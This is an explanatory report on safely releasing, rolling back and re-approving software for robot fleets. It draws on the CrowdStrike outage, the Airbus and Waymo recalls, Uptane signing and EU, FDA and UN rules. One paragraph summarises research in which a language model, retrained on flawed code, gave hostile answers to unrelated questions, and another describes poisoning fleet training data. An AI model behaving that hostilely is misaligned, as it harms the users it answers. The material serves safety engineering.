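The company begins by choosing which robots get the release first. The least disruptive choice is its own warehouse, where the staff know the robots and expect problems. CrowdStrike, a cybersecurity company, similarly releases new versions of its main program to its own staff, then to early adopters and then to all customers, according to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). But expert staff on dry floors may never trigger a fault in the release. The first 50 warehouse robots should therefore come from both busy and quiet sites and include old and new scanners and worn and fresh brake pads.

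Two versions that each work well alone may conflict when they run at the same site. For example, if the new version passes oncoming robots on the left and the old one passes on the right, the robots may block each other. Converting a whole site at once avoids this, but makes it harder to tell whether the software or the site caused a difference in the results. Simulating mixed traffic beforehand would help the company choose between the two approaches.

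The waiting time for each group must be long enough to collect sufficient robot-hours and to include scheduled or seasonal events, such as the night shift, the weekly restart of the route server and the rush before a holiday. Two quiet weeks in August would miss the holiday rush no matter how many robots took part.

Before anybody installs the release, the board writes down what will stop the rollout, for the same reason that it fixes the acceptance criteria in advance. A single contact with a person might be enough. More common events need a threshold, which is hard to choose because the number of events varies by chance. Suppose the old version averages one needless stop per 1,000 robot-hours, and 50 robots running it would make about seven needless stops in two weeks. If the board halts the rollout at 13 stops, it will halt an equally good new version about 3% of the time, but it will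 catch a version that doubles the rate only 64% of the time. A lower threshold would catch more bad releases but also interrupt more good ones.

The rules should also specify who can halt the rollout. A night-shift supervisor who sees a robot hit somebody should be able to do so without waiting for the board to meet.

During the wait, analysts compare the new version with the old one over the same days. If orders double in November, both versions will probably have more near misses, and analysts who compared the new version's results with October's would mistake the effect of busier aisles for a problem with the new software. Analysts also need to explain results that are much better than testing predicted, because the monitoring may be missing incidents.

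If no stop rule applies, the board widens the release, perhaps to 10% of the fleet, then half, then all of it, with a new wait each time. If one does apply, the board halts further installations and decides what to do with the robots that already have the release.

### Why a moving robot is harder to roll back than a server

Software is harder to roll back on a robot than on a web server. An operator can send the server's visitors to another machine that still runs the old version, then restart the server. A robot may be halfway along an aisle with a full pallet when the order to roll back arrives. Restarting its computer there would leave it without working perception or motion control, and a humanoid might fall over. The robot first has to set down its load and park where it won't block a fire exit. The faulty software has to do that driving, so the company may need to lower the speed limit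 or send people to move the robots.

An order that stops all the robots where they stand is quicker, but it could block every aisle at once. If Carscoops's source is right, an order of this kind caused the Wuhan stoppage. The company should therefore test its emergency halt on a few robots before it needs to use it on thousands.

The old version may also no longer work on the robot. Technicians may have replaced a scanner since the update, or the new release may have converted the stored maps to a format the old one can't read. Engineers should test returning to the old version on the test robot before release, including with any hardware that has changed.

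In November 2025, Airbus had to reverse a software update on most of about 6,000 aircraft after a JetBlue A320 dropped in altitude. Investigators suspected, but had not proved, that solar radiation had disturbed a flight-control computer. The fix was to reinstall an earlier version of the software that handles the nose angle, according to TRT World's *Airbus races to restore fleet after record recall over software flaw*. Technicians carried a device into each cockpit and loaded the software by cable, a method meant to prevent cyberattacks. Airbus first estimated three hours per aircraft. At least one major airline didn't have enough of the devices, and some older aircraft needed new computers.

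Airbus also lacked complete, up-to-date information on which version each aircraft was running. Its first alert did not list the serial numbers of the affected aircraft, so airlines had to work out which aircraft needed the change. Airbus (2025) reported that by 1 December, three days after the alert, fewer than 100 of the 6,000 aircraft were still waiting. The work went fast partly because an aircraft on the ground is already in a safe place, so regulators could require the change before the next flight.

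An operator can sometimes remove the danger by limiting where or in what conditions its robots run while engineers prepare a fix. In May 2026, Waymo stopped freeway rides while it improved its software for construction zones and flooded roads, but kept most of its service running on ordinary streets, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo suspends all freeway rides over safety* (2026). The following month it recalled nearly 4,000 cars, all of which had the construction-zone fault, according to ABC11's *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis due to software glitch* (2026). This approach works only if the operator can exclude the places or conditions where the fault appears. For example, a warehouse company could keep robots off ramps, but it would have to close the aisles to keep them away from crouching workers.

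### The limits Waymo sets at approval

According to Favarò and colleagues, Waymo's Safety Board attaches conditions to an approval, including a phased rollout plan for each city with extra monitoring at the start. The board caps the fleet's mileage because total harm depends on both the accident rate and the distance driven.

A mileage cap is useful when the accident rate is uncertain. Suppose a board's best estimate is one serious injury in 10 million miles, but it can't rule out one in 2 million. Over 4 million miles, the expected number of injuries would be 0.4 at the first rate and two at the second. A cap of 500,000 miles would limit the expected number to 0.25 even at the higher rate. The board could raise the cap as evidence accumulates.

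Waymo divides the permitted mileage among its cities because the same operating domain can involve different conditions in each one. Waymo might allow driving in moderate rain in two cities, but one may have such rain every week and the other twice a year. If there is little evidence about wet roads, the company can put more of the early mileage in the drier city. Favarò and colleagues add that the aim is not to disfavour any location.

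Waymo also considers the planned scale of the service when it sets target rates for improper stops and stranded cars. A rate that strands one car a day in a small fleet would strand 50 a day in a fleet 50 times as large, perhaps several on the same street. Separate reviews check whether the company's operations and incident teams can support the release. Such a review might have exposed the weakness of Baidu's help line.

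These limits do more to control average exposure than to control simultaneous failure. A fleet that has used only a tenth of its permitted mileage can still stop all at once when the power fails. To reduce that risk, a board also has to limit how many vehicles run the new version at the same time. Favarò and colleagues give no figures for the size of Waymo's first groups, its waiting times or its mileage caps, so outsiders cannot judge how cautious the rollouts are.

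### Making sure robots install only the reviewed software

The board's limits offer little protection if the robots run software the board never reviewed. Each approved release therefore has a signature based on a *hash*, a short string of characters calculated from the file that changes if the file does. Someone signs the hash with a secret key, and each robot calculates the hash of the file it received and compares it with the signed one. An attacker who replaces the file can't sign the new file's hash without the key.

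Uptane, an open standard for updating the software in road vehicles, divides this job between two servers. The *image repository* holds the approved files and their signed descriptions. People control it, and it changes fairly rarely. The *director repository* is mostly automatic and selects which file each vehicle should install. It has to respond to vehicles at any time, so its signing keys are online. Linux Foundation's *Secure OTA Updates for Vehicles with Uptane* (2017) explains that the image repository's keys can stay offline, where an attacker can't reach them over the internet.

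On a warehouse robot, an update would work like this:

1. The robot sends the director a signed list of the software it is running.
2. The director checks the list against the company's records, chooses a new version and signs an instruction for that robot's computer.
3. The robot downloads the signed descriptions from both servers and checks their signatures, expiry dates and version numbers.
4. The robot confirms that both descriptions refer to the same file.
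5. The robot downloads the file, checks its size and hash, and installs it only if everything matches.

An attacker who takes over the director can't add a malicious file, but could order a genuine old version with a known weakness or one meant for different hardware. Uptane therefore recommends that each description include a *release counter*, which goes up with every version, and a list of compatible hardware. The robot can then refuse a file with a lower counter or the wrong hardware. The counter complicates a legitimate rollback, because the company has to reissue the old software under a higher number.

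The standard also lets a company require several signatures on the same description. The warehouse company could give one key to its head of engineering and another to the outside assessor, and set the robots to accept only files that both have signed. The assessor could then block a release, and managers who wanted to ignore a negative verdict would first have to change the rules on the robots.

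The same system can run the staged rollout, because the director can assign the new version to 50 robots and leave the others on their current version. The company can also use the signed lists to check which version each robot last reported, information that Airbus did not fully have in 2025.

Uptane protects delivery but not the work that comes before it. If someone inserts malicious code while engineers are building a file, it will still get valid signatures and every robot will accept it. Uptane explicitly excludes this threat and physical tampering from its scope. It also notes that some vehicle computers don't have enough storage to undo a bad installation. Flaws in robots' wireless links have shown that companies must secure the links as well as the files they send over them.

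### The update that skipped the stages

On 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers (Infosecurity Magazine, *CrowdStrike Shares How a Rapid Response Content Update Caused Global Outage*, 2024). Airlines, banks and hospitals were among those affected. The update had valid internal approval, and no attacker was involved. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) describes the incident in detail.

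CrowdStrike's program, Falcon, monitors each computer for signs of an attack. New versions of the program go through extensive tests and the staged release described above, and customers can choose to stay one or two versions behind. CrowdStrike also updates the program with smaller files, called Rapid Response Content, that specify which patterns to look for. The company regarded these files as configuration data rather than code and sent them out quickly to protect customers against new threats. An automatic validator checked each file, but there was no staged release.

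The fault had been in the program since February. One type of pattern had 21 fields, but the program supplied only 20 values to compare with them. Every test, and the first four files of this type that CrowdStrike released, allowed any value in the 21st field, so the program never tried to read a 21st value and the error stayed hidden. One of the new patterns in July required a specific value there. The validator was built on the assumption that the program would supply 21 values, so it passed the file. When the program tried to read the missing value, it read memory outside the list and Windows crashed.

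CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. This protected computers that had not yet received it but did not repair the ones that had already crashed. Ten days after the release, the number of Windows computers online was about 99% of normal. A robot fleet could face the same problem if an update disabled the program that receives updates, because someone would then have to visit each machine to fix it.

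A staged release would have made the outage much smaller. If CrowdStrike had first sent the file to 1% of those computers and waited an hour, about 85,000 would have crashed. That would still have been serious, but this fault was so frequent that a much smaller group would have revealed it. Running the actual file on one test computer would probably have revealed it too. CrowdStrike relied instead on a stress test it had run in March with a different file, the validator and the earlier successful releases.

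Speed was a reasonable aim, because a security company that waits weeks can leave its customers open to attack. But releasing to a small group first and waiting briefly would have delayed protection only slightly. CrowdStrike has since added tests for every new file and now releases each file to successively larger groups, with a wait after each group. Customers can now choose when and where these files arrive, and the company hired two outside firms to review its code.

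Robots have files like this too, including maps, speed limits and lists of closed areas. The 2019 pallet accident followed a change to such settings. A warehouse company that stages its software but sends map changes to all 5,000 robots at once has the same gap. It could give urgent changes a shorter wait, but any file that can alter how a robot moves should go to a few robots first.

### When one robot's data can change them all

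A network can also carry information back from the robots. In *fleet learning*, robots send recordings of their work to the company, where engineers use the recordings to train a new version of the neural network. The company then sends that version to the whole fleet. If one robot meets an unfamiliar kind of trolley, all the others can learn to recognise it. CrowdStrike similarly uses data from customers' computers to improve the models that detect attacks.

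The same loop can turn one robot's mechanical fault into an error in every robot. Suppose a robot's scanner points slightly too high and misses low pallets. If the company uses scanner readings to label camera images for training, the network may learn from this robot's data to classify low pallets as empty floor. After the next update, robots with correctly aimed scanners could make the same mistake.

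In a fleet of 5,000 robots, one robot with a faulty scanner may supply a large share of the recordings that engineers select, even though it would supply only 0.02% of the data if all robots contributed equally. Engineers usually want recordings of unusual events, because the robots already handle ordinary ones well, and a robot with a faulty scanner has more unusual events than a healthy one. A saboteur could exploit this by staging strange scenes in front of a single robot.

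The company can limit the risk by recording which robot supplied each piece of data and capping the share that any one robot contributes. It should test the retrained network on situations that engineers collected and checked separately, because a test set drawn from the same uploads may contain the same mistakes. Even then, good test results do not guarantee that the data is sound, as Toyota's researchers found with their scaling bug.

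A retrained network is a new release candidate even if the code hasn't changed, and how much of the approval chain it has to repeat depends on the rules for changed software. If each robot instead adjusts its own network while it works, the fleet soon contains 5,000 different versions, none of which matches the hash the committee approved. Rolling back to the old network removes the mistake from the robots, but the bad recordings remain in the company's training data, and the next version may learn from them again.

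Even a request for data can cause a failure. CrowdStrike sent out the July 2024 file to gather information about possible new attack techniques, and according to one account, Baidu's cars stopped in Wuhan because engineers wanted data from them. A company should try such requests on a few robots first, especially any that could interrupt the robots' work.

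## When must changed software be approved again?

An approval covers one configuration in one operating domain, so strictly speaking it ends as soon as anyone changes the software. This rule is practical for a machine that changes every few years, but a robot company may have a new version every week, and a full review can easily take longer than that.

Frequent releases also stop any version from building up a safety record. If all 5,000 warehouse robots get new software every Monday, no version runs for more than 350,000 robot-hours. By the rule of three, a week without an injury is compatible with software that injures three people a week on average. To claim a lower injury rate, the company has to count the hours of earlier versions, and it needs a reason to think those hours still apply to the new one.

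With learned models, that reason is harder to find. Suppose each warehouse robot has an arm that lifts packages from shelves onto its deck. With the old grasping model, the arm often drops soft plastic bags, so engineers retrain the model with 2,000 new recordings of bags. The code and the arm stay the same, but the retraining may also have changed how the robot grips everything else.

### Four rules for deciding

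The strictest rule is to review every release. Waymo requires a new readiness determination for any new version of its driving software, so nobody has to judge whether a software change is big enough to need one. It also requires one for a major hardware change, a new operating mode or a significant expansion of the operating domain. The depth of the review varies and is greatest when the company removes the human operator.

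Favarò and colleagues explain that Waymo's reviewers combine tests of each new configuration with data from earlier approved ones, as long as the older data remain "behaviorally relevant". The reviewers also compare the predicted collision rate with that of earlier releases and link any difference to particular engineering changes. A new set of sensors or a new car model can lead to additional reviews. The weakness of this rule is the workload, because a board with 52 releases a year may give each one only a quick look.

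Another rule is to review only substantial changes. The EU's Machinery Regulation, adopted in 2023 and due to apply from 20 January 2027, defines a "substantial modification" by conditions that must all hold:

- Somebody changes the machine, physically or digitally, after it has gone on sale or into service.
- The manufacturer did not foresee or plan the change.
- The change affects safety by creating a new hazard or increasing an existing risk.
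- Dealing with that danger requires either new guards or protective devices that involve altering the existing safety control system, or extra measures to keep the machine stable or strong enough.

Anyone who makes a substantial change professionally takes on the manufacturer's legal duties and has to repeat the conformity assessment, which for some machines involves an outside body. The last condition makes the definition narrow. A software change could double the rate of a dangerous error and still not be "substantial" if a lower speed setting would deal with it. The definition also excludes changes the manufacturer planned. The manufacturer should have considered these in the original risk assessment, which has to cover any behaviour the machine is designed to develop over time.

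A third approach is to approve a plan for future changes. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) normally requires a new submission when a change to a medical device it has cleared could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Since the law changed in December 2022, a manufacturer can instead submit a *predetermined change control plan* with the device. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes described in it without a new submission.

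FDA guidance finalised in December 2024 recommends that a plan for changes to a device with a learned model have three parts. The first describes the specific changes. The second, the protocol, sets out how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test it and deliver the update. The third assesses the benefits and risks of each change and of all the changes together. A change needs no new submission if the change and the way the manufacturer made it are consistent with the plan. If the retrained model misses one of the plan's acceptance criteria, the manufacturer should record the failure and not release the model.

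Reviewers commit to the criteria before they see any results, as with Waymo's targets. But they are also approving software that does not yet exist, so the outcome depends on how well the criteria cover what could go wrong.

The remaining option is to certify the update process and let the manufacturer judge most updates itself. Regulation 156 of the UN (2021) does this for cars, lorries, trailers and farm vehicles. A government authority assesses how the manufacturer manages updates and issues a certificate valid for up to three years. In the Netherlands, for instance, the vehicle authority or a technical service that it designates carries out an audit first, according to RDW's *Software updates*. For each update, the manufacturer must then work out and record:

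- whether it affects any system that has *type approval*, meaning official approval of a design that covers every vehicle built to it
- whether it adds, alters or enables functions that were absent or switched off at approval
- whether the earlier test results still cover the vehicle
- whether it affects anything else the vehicle needs to operate safely.

The manufacturer must also confirm that the update has passed verification and validation. If the update changes the vehicle type's technical performance or required documents, the manufacturer must notify the authority, which can accept that the vehicle still complies or require another test report. The regulation's definition of a software update includes changes to configuration parameters. A similar rule for warehouse robots would have covered the edited zone in the 2019 pallet accident.

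However, the manufacturer answers these questions about its own product, and if the answers are no, most updates never reach the authority. The inspector general criticised the FAA for a similar arrangement after the 737 MAX crashes.

Officials are still working out parts of the system. GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a website that tracks vehicle rules, lists a UN action plan from November 2025 that includes determining how updates affect existing approvals. In March 2026, Germany reported a case in which one authority had certified a manufacturer's update process and another had approved the vehicle, which caused problems with assessment and enforcement. Germany proposed that the same authority do both. Britain objected that this would have huge consequences for manufacturers that use several authorities.

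Amendments to the regulation became binding on 4 June 2026 (UN, 2026). They require identification numbers for the approved software in systems that the manufacturer plans to update (GlobalAutoRegs summary). The numbers help an inspector identify the software a vehicle is running, but not determine whether an update needed a new review. In May 2026, the UN group on driverless vehicles still listed "system updates and thresholds" as a subject for future work (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026).

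### Finding out what a change has affected

Each rule depends on somebody knowing what the change did. Engineers have two main ways to find out. *Change-impact analysis* traces which other parts of the system depend on the changed part. *Regression testing* repeats old tests to check that functions that used to work still do. The US directive on autonomous weapons requires new tests after a change.

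In conventional code, engineers can trace which parts of the software a change affects and repeat the tests for those parts. If a programmer changes how the robot chooses a route, engineers can list every function that uses the route and test those functions again. The old test results for the unchanged code that reads the emergency-stop button still apply if that code shares no data, memory or processor time with the route planner. Engineers can miss a dependency, but they can search the code for it.

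A neural network has no equivalent list. Retraining can adjust millions of numerical weights at once, and each may influence the grip on every kind of package. Comparing the old and new files shows that the weights differ, but not how the network's behaviour will change. Testers therefore can't safely skip any behaviour on the assumption that retraining left it unchanged.

*Emergent Misalignment* (Betley, Tan and colleagues, 2025) gives an extreme example, from language models, of a change that affected unrelated behavior. The researchers retrained a model on 6,000 examples of code with hidden security flaws. On selected questions unrelated to code, the retrained model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, and the original model never did. A grasping model won't fail in that way, but an engineer who listed only coding tasks as affected by the change would have missed the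 harmful answers.

Engineers can still run regression tests on a neural network, but the tests cover only the cases they run. For the new grasping model, the engineers rebuild 10,000 past grasps in a simulator and try both versions on each. Replaying the old camera images would not be enough, because the new model moves the arm differently and the camera would soon capture views that are not in the recordings.

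| Package | Grasps | Old model succeeded | New model succeeded | Old succeeded but new failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft bags | 1,000 | 700 | 900 | 20 |
| Light boxes | 7,000 | 6,930 | 6,940 | 40 |
| Heavy boxes | 2,000 | 1,970 | 1,930 | 60 |
| All | 10,000 | 9,600 | 9,770 | 120 |

The overall success rate rises from 96% to 97.7%, and the robot handles bags better, as intended. But the new model fails on 70 heavy boxes instead of 30, and heavy boxes are the packages most likely to break someone's foot. A board that saw only the overall rate would miss the increase in heavy-box failures.

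Researchers call the cases in the last column *negative flips*. *Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2021) showed that image classifiers produce them even when the new version is more accurate overall, and proposed a training method that reduces them. Some flips happen by chance. If each attempt varies independently, the old model run twice on the heavy boxes would fail the second time on about 30 that it had lifted the first time. The new model has 60 negative flips, twice as many, so the engineers should look at what those boxes have in common.

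Repeated use also weakens a regression test. If engineers retrain the model 20 times and keep the version with the best score on the same 10,000 grasps, they are partly choosing the version that happens to suit those grasps. A separate team should therefore hold back some test cases and use them only on the version the engineers want to release.

Engineers can still use impact analysis outside the network, because they can trace where its output goes even if they can't trace what happens inside. The arm puts boxes on the deck, and their position affects whether they stay there when the robot brakes. If the new model sets heavy boxes closer to the front edge, the engineers have to repeat the braking tests with boxes there. Most of the evidence for a separate function that stops the arm near a person can remain valid, provided that the new movements stay within the speeds and distances in the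 original tests. A company that keeps its safety functions outside the learned model will therefore have less to re-approve after each retraining.

### Research on updated models

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared ways of teaching existing language models and a robot model new tasks. They found that how much a model forgot depended on how far its behaviour on the new task had moved from the original model's. For equal performance on the new task, reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from the results of its own attempts, caused less forgetting than training on examples. A release board could ask for a measurement of how far behaviour has shifted as an early warning that an update may have affected other tasks, although a small average shift might still include one dangerous change.

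Another approach tries to prove that an update is safe. *Provably Safe Model Updates* (2025) calculates a region around the approved weights within which every network meets a stated requirement. If retraining keeps the weights inside the region, the guarantee still holds, whatever data the engineers used. Reviewers could approve the region once, which would be close to a mathematical version of the FDA's plan. But the guarantee covers only the stated requirement, and for a grasping model, a requirement such as "does not drop heavy boxes" is hard to state in terms of camera images.

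Engineers can also reuse parts of an old proof when a network changes slightly. In *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (2023), Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues found that this was faster than starting again, by 2.4 times on average for image classifiers and 3.8 times for a set of aircraft collision-avoidance networks. The aircraft networks have only 300 neurons each, whereas a model that turns camera images into arm movements can have millions. For a model of that size, a company has to rely mainly on trials, and the towel and carrot experiments with STEP showed how many trials it can take to detect a small difference.

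### One retrained model under each rule

If the warehouse company reviews every release, the grasping model goes to the release board. The board sees the results for each kind of package and asks about the heavy boxes. It can reuse the evidence on driving and stopping, apart from the braking tests that depend on where the boxes sit. The board could reasonably approve the new model for bags and light boxes and keep the old one for heavy boxes. The robot would then need to reliably distinguish heavy boxes from other packages before lifting, and the board should ask for evidence that it can.

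Under the EU's definition, whether the change is a substantial modification depends first on who retrained the model. If the robot's manufacturer did it and had planned for such updates, the change is not substantial, whatever the test results. If the warehouse company did it and the manufacturer had not planned for it, the answer also depends on whether the risk has increased, which it has because the robot drops more heavy boxes. If a weight limit in the software is enough to protect people, the change is still not substantial. If the company has to add a scanner that detects feet under the arm and connect it to the safety control system, the change is substantial and the company takes on the manufacturer's duties.

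Under this definition, the same 40 extra failures can lead to a full conformity assessment or to none, so it is not a good way for a release board to decide whether a new model needs testing. It makes more sense as a way to decide who is legally responsible for an altered machine.

If the board approved a plan for changes in advance, the plan's criteria determine whether the company can release the retrained model. Suppose the board agreed in January that engineers could retrain the model on recordings from the company's own sites, as long as they didn't change the arm's speed or force. The plan might require that the overall success rate not fall and that no package type's failure rate rise by more than half a percentage point. The failure rate for heavy boxes has risen from 1.5% to 3.5%, so the company can't release the model. The engineers can add recordings of heavy boxes, retrain the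 model and test it on new cases. If the plan had covered only the overall success rate, the company could have installed the model without the board seeing the problem.

Under a certified process like the UN's, the company's own staff would first judge whether the earlier test results still cover the robot. If an authority had approved the arm based on grasping tests with the old model, those results would no longer cover it, and the authority could demand another report. If the authority had approved only the emergency stop, the staff could record that the update did not affect an approved system. They would still have to consider whether the update affected safe operation and confirm that it had passed their own tests, but nobody outside the company would need to see the results.

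The best arrangement for this fleet is probably to cover routine retraining with a plan that sets separate limits for each kind of package, and to fully review every other change. Someone outside the development team, with no stake in the release date, should decide which changes fit the plan.

### Code that AI writes

AI coding tools increase the number of changes that need a decision. In March 2025, AI generated 95% of the code at about a quarter of the newest companies backed by the start-up investor Y Combinator, according to the National Academies' *Defense Software for a Contested Future* (2025). According to US defence guidance on Code.mil, these tools shift engineers' work from creating software to reviewing it.

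The US Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense, has set rules for AI-generated code in its own software. Its chief information officer signed them on 31 August 2026, and they took effect on 8 September (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*). *DoWI 8430.01* (2026) tells staff to treat AI-generated code as "unverified input". A human must review and approve any AI-generated change to functions critical to safety or security. Developers remain fully accountable for the code and must keep a record of the AI models and significant datasets they used to write or test it.

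The instruction also applies to tests that AI writes. This is important because code and tests from the same model may share a mistake, as they can when one engineer writes both.

These rules are in some tension with the rest of the instruction. The department wants testing to consist of "continuous activities, not final gates", with decisions made at the lowest practical level, but human approval of a safety-critical change is a gate. Automatic tests after every change are a good idea, and the instruction keeps periodic independent government tests for cybersecurity. However, the rule does not specify who must approve a safety-critical change or how long the review should take, so a developer could ask an AI model for a change, read it quickly and approve it alone.

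The more code reviewers have to read, the harder it is for them to keep up. Kemerer and Paulk (2009), in *The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality*, found that individual reviewers were effective at a rate of 200 lines an hour or fewer. At 200 lines an hour, reviewing 20,000 lines of new code would take 100 hours, and an AI tool can write that much code in far less time.

Reviewers also spend time reading code they reject. Teams at the US Navy's weapons centre in Dahlgren, Virginia, reject about 70% of AI-generated code before it reaches production, the centre's software modernisation lead told GovCIO Media (*Federal Developers Treat AI Like a Junior Engineer*). At that rate, a team must check more than 3,300 lines for every 1,000 it keeps. The high rejection rate suggests that reviewers are not simply approving whatever the AI produces, but it doesn't measure how many faults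 they miss or how much of the code failed automatic tests before anyone read it.

Evidence from commercial companies suggests that the queue of code changes awaiting review is growing. Faros AI, which sells tools for measuring engineering teams, reported in *The AI Productivity Paradox* (2025) that teams with high AI use merged 98% more code changes, while review time rose by 91%. Other differences between the teams may explain part of these increases. AI tools have improved since then, but better tools also write more code, so there is little reason to expect the queue to shrink by itself.

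Careful human review of every line therefore looks unrealistic. Reviewing just the safety-critical parts is more feasible if developers keep those parts small. One person needs ten hours to read a stopping function of 2,000 lines, and two people could read it separately within a week. This works only if the rest of the software can't interfere with the function, so the reviewers also have to check for interference whenever the surrounding code changes.

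The company should also test its reviewers by inserting known faults into some of the changes, on a separate copy of the software, and counting how many they find. If reviewers catch nine out of ten faults when they read 1,000 lines a day but only five out of ten at 5,000, the board has a reason to limit the number of safety-critical changes in each release, however quickly the AI can write them.

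## Who has to approve under current rules, and when can approval be waived?

So far, companies have mostly set up the approval chain themselves. The law requires outside approval only for some machines, depending mainly on what they are for. In the US, a company could install the same perception network in a warehouse robot without any government approval, in a Californian driverless taxi with permits from two state agencies, or in an autonomous weapon with the approval of three senior defence officials.

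### The UN rules for driverless vehicles

On 24 June 2026, a UN forum that harmonises vehicle rules adopted the first global rules for vehicles that do all the driving themselves. It adopted two versions because its members belong to two treaties. The UN Regulation, under a 1958 treaty, is for countries where a government authority approves each type of vehicle before it goes on sale. The Global Technical Regulation, under a 1998 treaty, also works in countries without such approval.

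Both versions require similar evidence. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, the manufacturer must have an audited safety management system, an organised way of finding and controlling risks throughout the driving system's life. It must test the vehicle in simulation, on a track and on real roads, and show that its test tools are credible. The vehicle must drive at least as well as a competent human. After release, the manufacturer must monitor and report how its vehicles perform, and each vehicle must record safety data. The manufacturer must also write a safety case covering the whole driving task, according to a summary in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026).

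Vehicle rules traditionally name a test and the result a part must achieve. The new rules rely more on the safety management system, the safety case and monitoring, as the drafting group's Japanese co-chair explained in March (minutes in GlobalAutoRegs, *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft a new United Nations*, 2026). This approach makes sense, because a manufacturer could tune its software to pass any short list of fixed tests. But it leaves more to the assessor's judgment. "A competent human driver" isn't defined numerically, and Waymo and BMW already use quite different human benchmarks, so two authorities could disagree about the same safety case. The forum's experts are writing a guide to interpretation, which may help.

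An expert from Sentient Futures proposed including animals in the definition of a road user. The draft already listed animal behaviours in as much detail as those of pedestrians and cyclists, but some experts asked whether vehicles would have to respond to insects if animals were included. The group postponed the question to a meeting in July.

The UN Regulation covers cars, buses, lorries and some small four-wheeled vehicles (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). Under it, the national approval authority can refuse a vehicle. If it approves the vehicle, other countries that apply the regulation accept the approval without repeating the assessment. In January, Switzerland's delegate asked whether the draft's requirements for an authority's competence also applied to authorities that only receive approvals. Britain's delegate replied that they applied only to the authority granting the approval. Accepting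 approvals from elsewhere avoids duplicate work, but one weak assessor can let a poorly examined vehicle into many countries.

The Global Technical Regulation leaves enforcement to each country. In the US, manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal standards, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can investigate and order recalls afterwards. If the US adopted the UN requirements under this system, a manufacturer would have to write a safety case, but no federal official would have to accept it before the first sale. US officials said in January that they would publish the draft for public comment. China's delegate described a national regulation based on the same draft but more detailed. Treaty membership doesn't fully determine whether a country issues type approvals, since Australia belongs to the 1958 treaty but does not issue them.

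The difference matters most when a safety case has a gap. If a manufacturer has hardly any evidence about driving in fog, an approval authority could refuse the vehicle or exclude fog from its operating domain before anybody rides in it. Under self-certification, the gap might be found only when an investigator asks for the file after a crash. But approval in advance helps only if the assessor notices the gap, and the FAA's engineers missed one when they reviewed the 737 MAX.

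UN News expected the rules to take effect about a month after the vote. New regulations under the 1958 treaty normally take effect at least six months after the UN notifies member countries, so the version that requires approval will more likely take effect in early 2027.

Both systems allow exceptions. Under the 1958 treaty, an authority can provisionally approve new technology that existing regulations don't fit, but other countries need not accept that approval. US law lets NHTSA exempt up to 2,500 vehicles a year per manufacturer from particular standards, for example to allow a car without a steering wheel. The manufacturer must show that the exempt vehicle is about as safe as one that meets the standard.

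### California's separate permits

The US has no federal approval for driving software, so states decide what to require on their roads. California's Department of Motor Vehicles issues three kinds of permit, which roughly follow the stages of the approval chain.

The first permit allows testing with a trained driver in the car. The company needs $5 million of insurance or an equivalent guarantee and has to report collisions. The second permit allows testing without a driver. The company must certify that it has tested the vehicle under controlled conditions resembling the intended operating domain. It also needs a communication link to the car and a plan for how police and firefighters should deal with the vehicle. The third permit, for deployment, lets the public use the vehicles outside a test programme. The company defines the operating domain, certifies that the cars cannot drive themselves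 outside it, and declares that it is satisfied from its tests that the cars are safe.

To charge passengers for driverless taxi rides, a company needs both a deployment permit from the motor-vehicle department and a permit from the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates passenger transport and has its own pilot and deployment stages. The motor-vehicle department can restrict or suspend a permit later, as it did with the driverless-taxi company Cruise in October 2023.

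The declaration of safety is the weakest part of this arrangement because the company decides what counts as enough testing. In April 2025, the department proposed requiring a safety case and a minimum test distance at each stage of 50,000 miles for ordinary cars and 500,000 for heavy vehicles. By the rule of three, a system that drives 50,000 miles without a crash could still have a crash rate of about one every 17,000 miles. American drivers have about one police-reported crash every 500,000 miles. A minimum distance can therefore screen out bad systems, but most of the evidence that a system is good has to come from the safety case.

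Since July 2026, Californian police have also been able to send the manufacturer a notice when a driverless car breaks a traffic law. The manufacturer must pass the notice to the motor-vehicle department, which gives the department information that doesn't depend on the company's own monitoring.

### Warehouse robots and humanoids

No US federal agency has to approve a warehouse robot's control software before an employer uses it. Workplace inspectors can investigate and fine the employer, but often only after someone has been hurt. For the 5,000 warehouse robots, a release board's power to veto a release would come from company policy or a customer's contract.

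The EU will require more from 20 January 2027, when the Machinery Regulation starts to apply. For most machines, the manufacturer will still assess conformity itself by analysing the risks, testing the machine, assembling a technical file and signing a declaration that the machine complies. National authorities can later inspect the machine, demand the source code or programming logic of its safety software, and take the machine off the market.

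The EU requires an outside assessment for a short list of products. The list includes safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning to perform a safety function, and machines with such systems built in. For those machines, the assessor has to examine only the built-in systems. The assessor is a *notified body*, an organisation that a government has designated for this work. If it refuses a certificate, the manufacturer can't legally sell the product in the EU.

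Whether an outside body must assess the robot therefore depends largely on what the learned model does in it. Suppose the warehouse robot plans its routes with a neural network, but a conventional laser scanner stops it when somebody is in the way. The network performs no safety function, so the manufacturer can do the assessment itself. If the company replaces the scanner with cameras and a network that recognises people, and the network keeps learning in service, an outside body has to assess that system. The requirement is less clear for a network that engineers train once and then freeze. One could argue that it is exempt because it no longer evolves, or that it is covered because the rule was written for networks that get their behaviour from training data.

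The rule gives companies another reason to keep learned models out of safety functions. However, it would not cover the retrained grasping model that dropped more heavy boxes, because a model used to lift boxes would probably not count as a safety component.

After release, the machine must keep a record of each version of its safety software for five years after that version is installed. If software makes the safety decisions, the machine must also record data about those decisions and keep it for a year. An investigator could then find out which version was running when a robot hit someone.

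Under a 2024 amendment, a national authority can let a manufacturer sell urgently needed machinery before a notified body has finished the outside assessment, but only if the EU has declared an emergency in its internal market. The manufacturer must still show that the machine meets the essential safety requirements.

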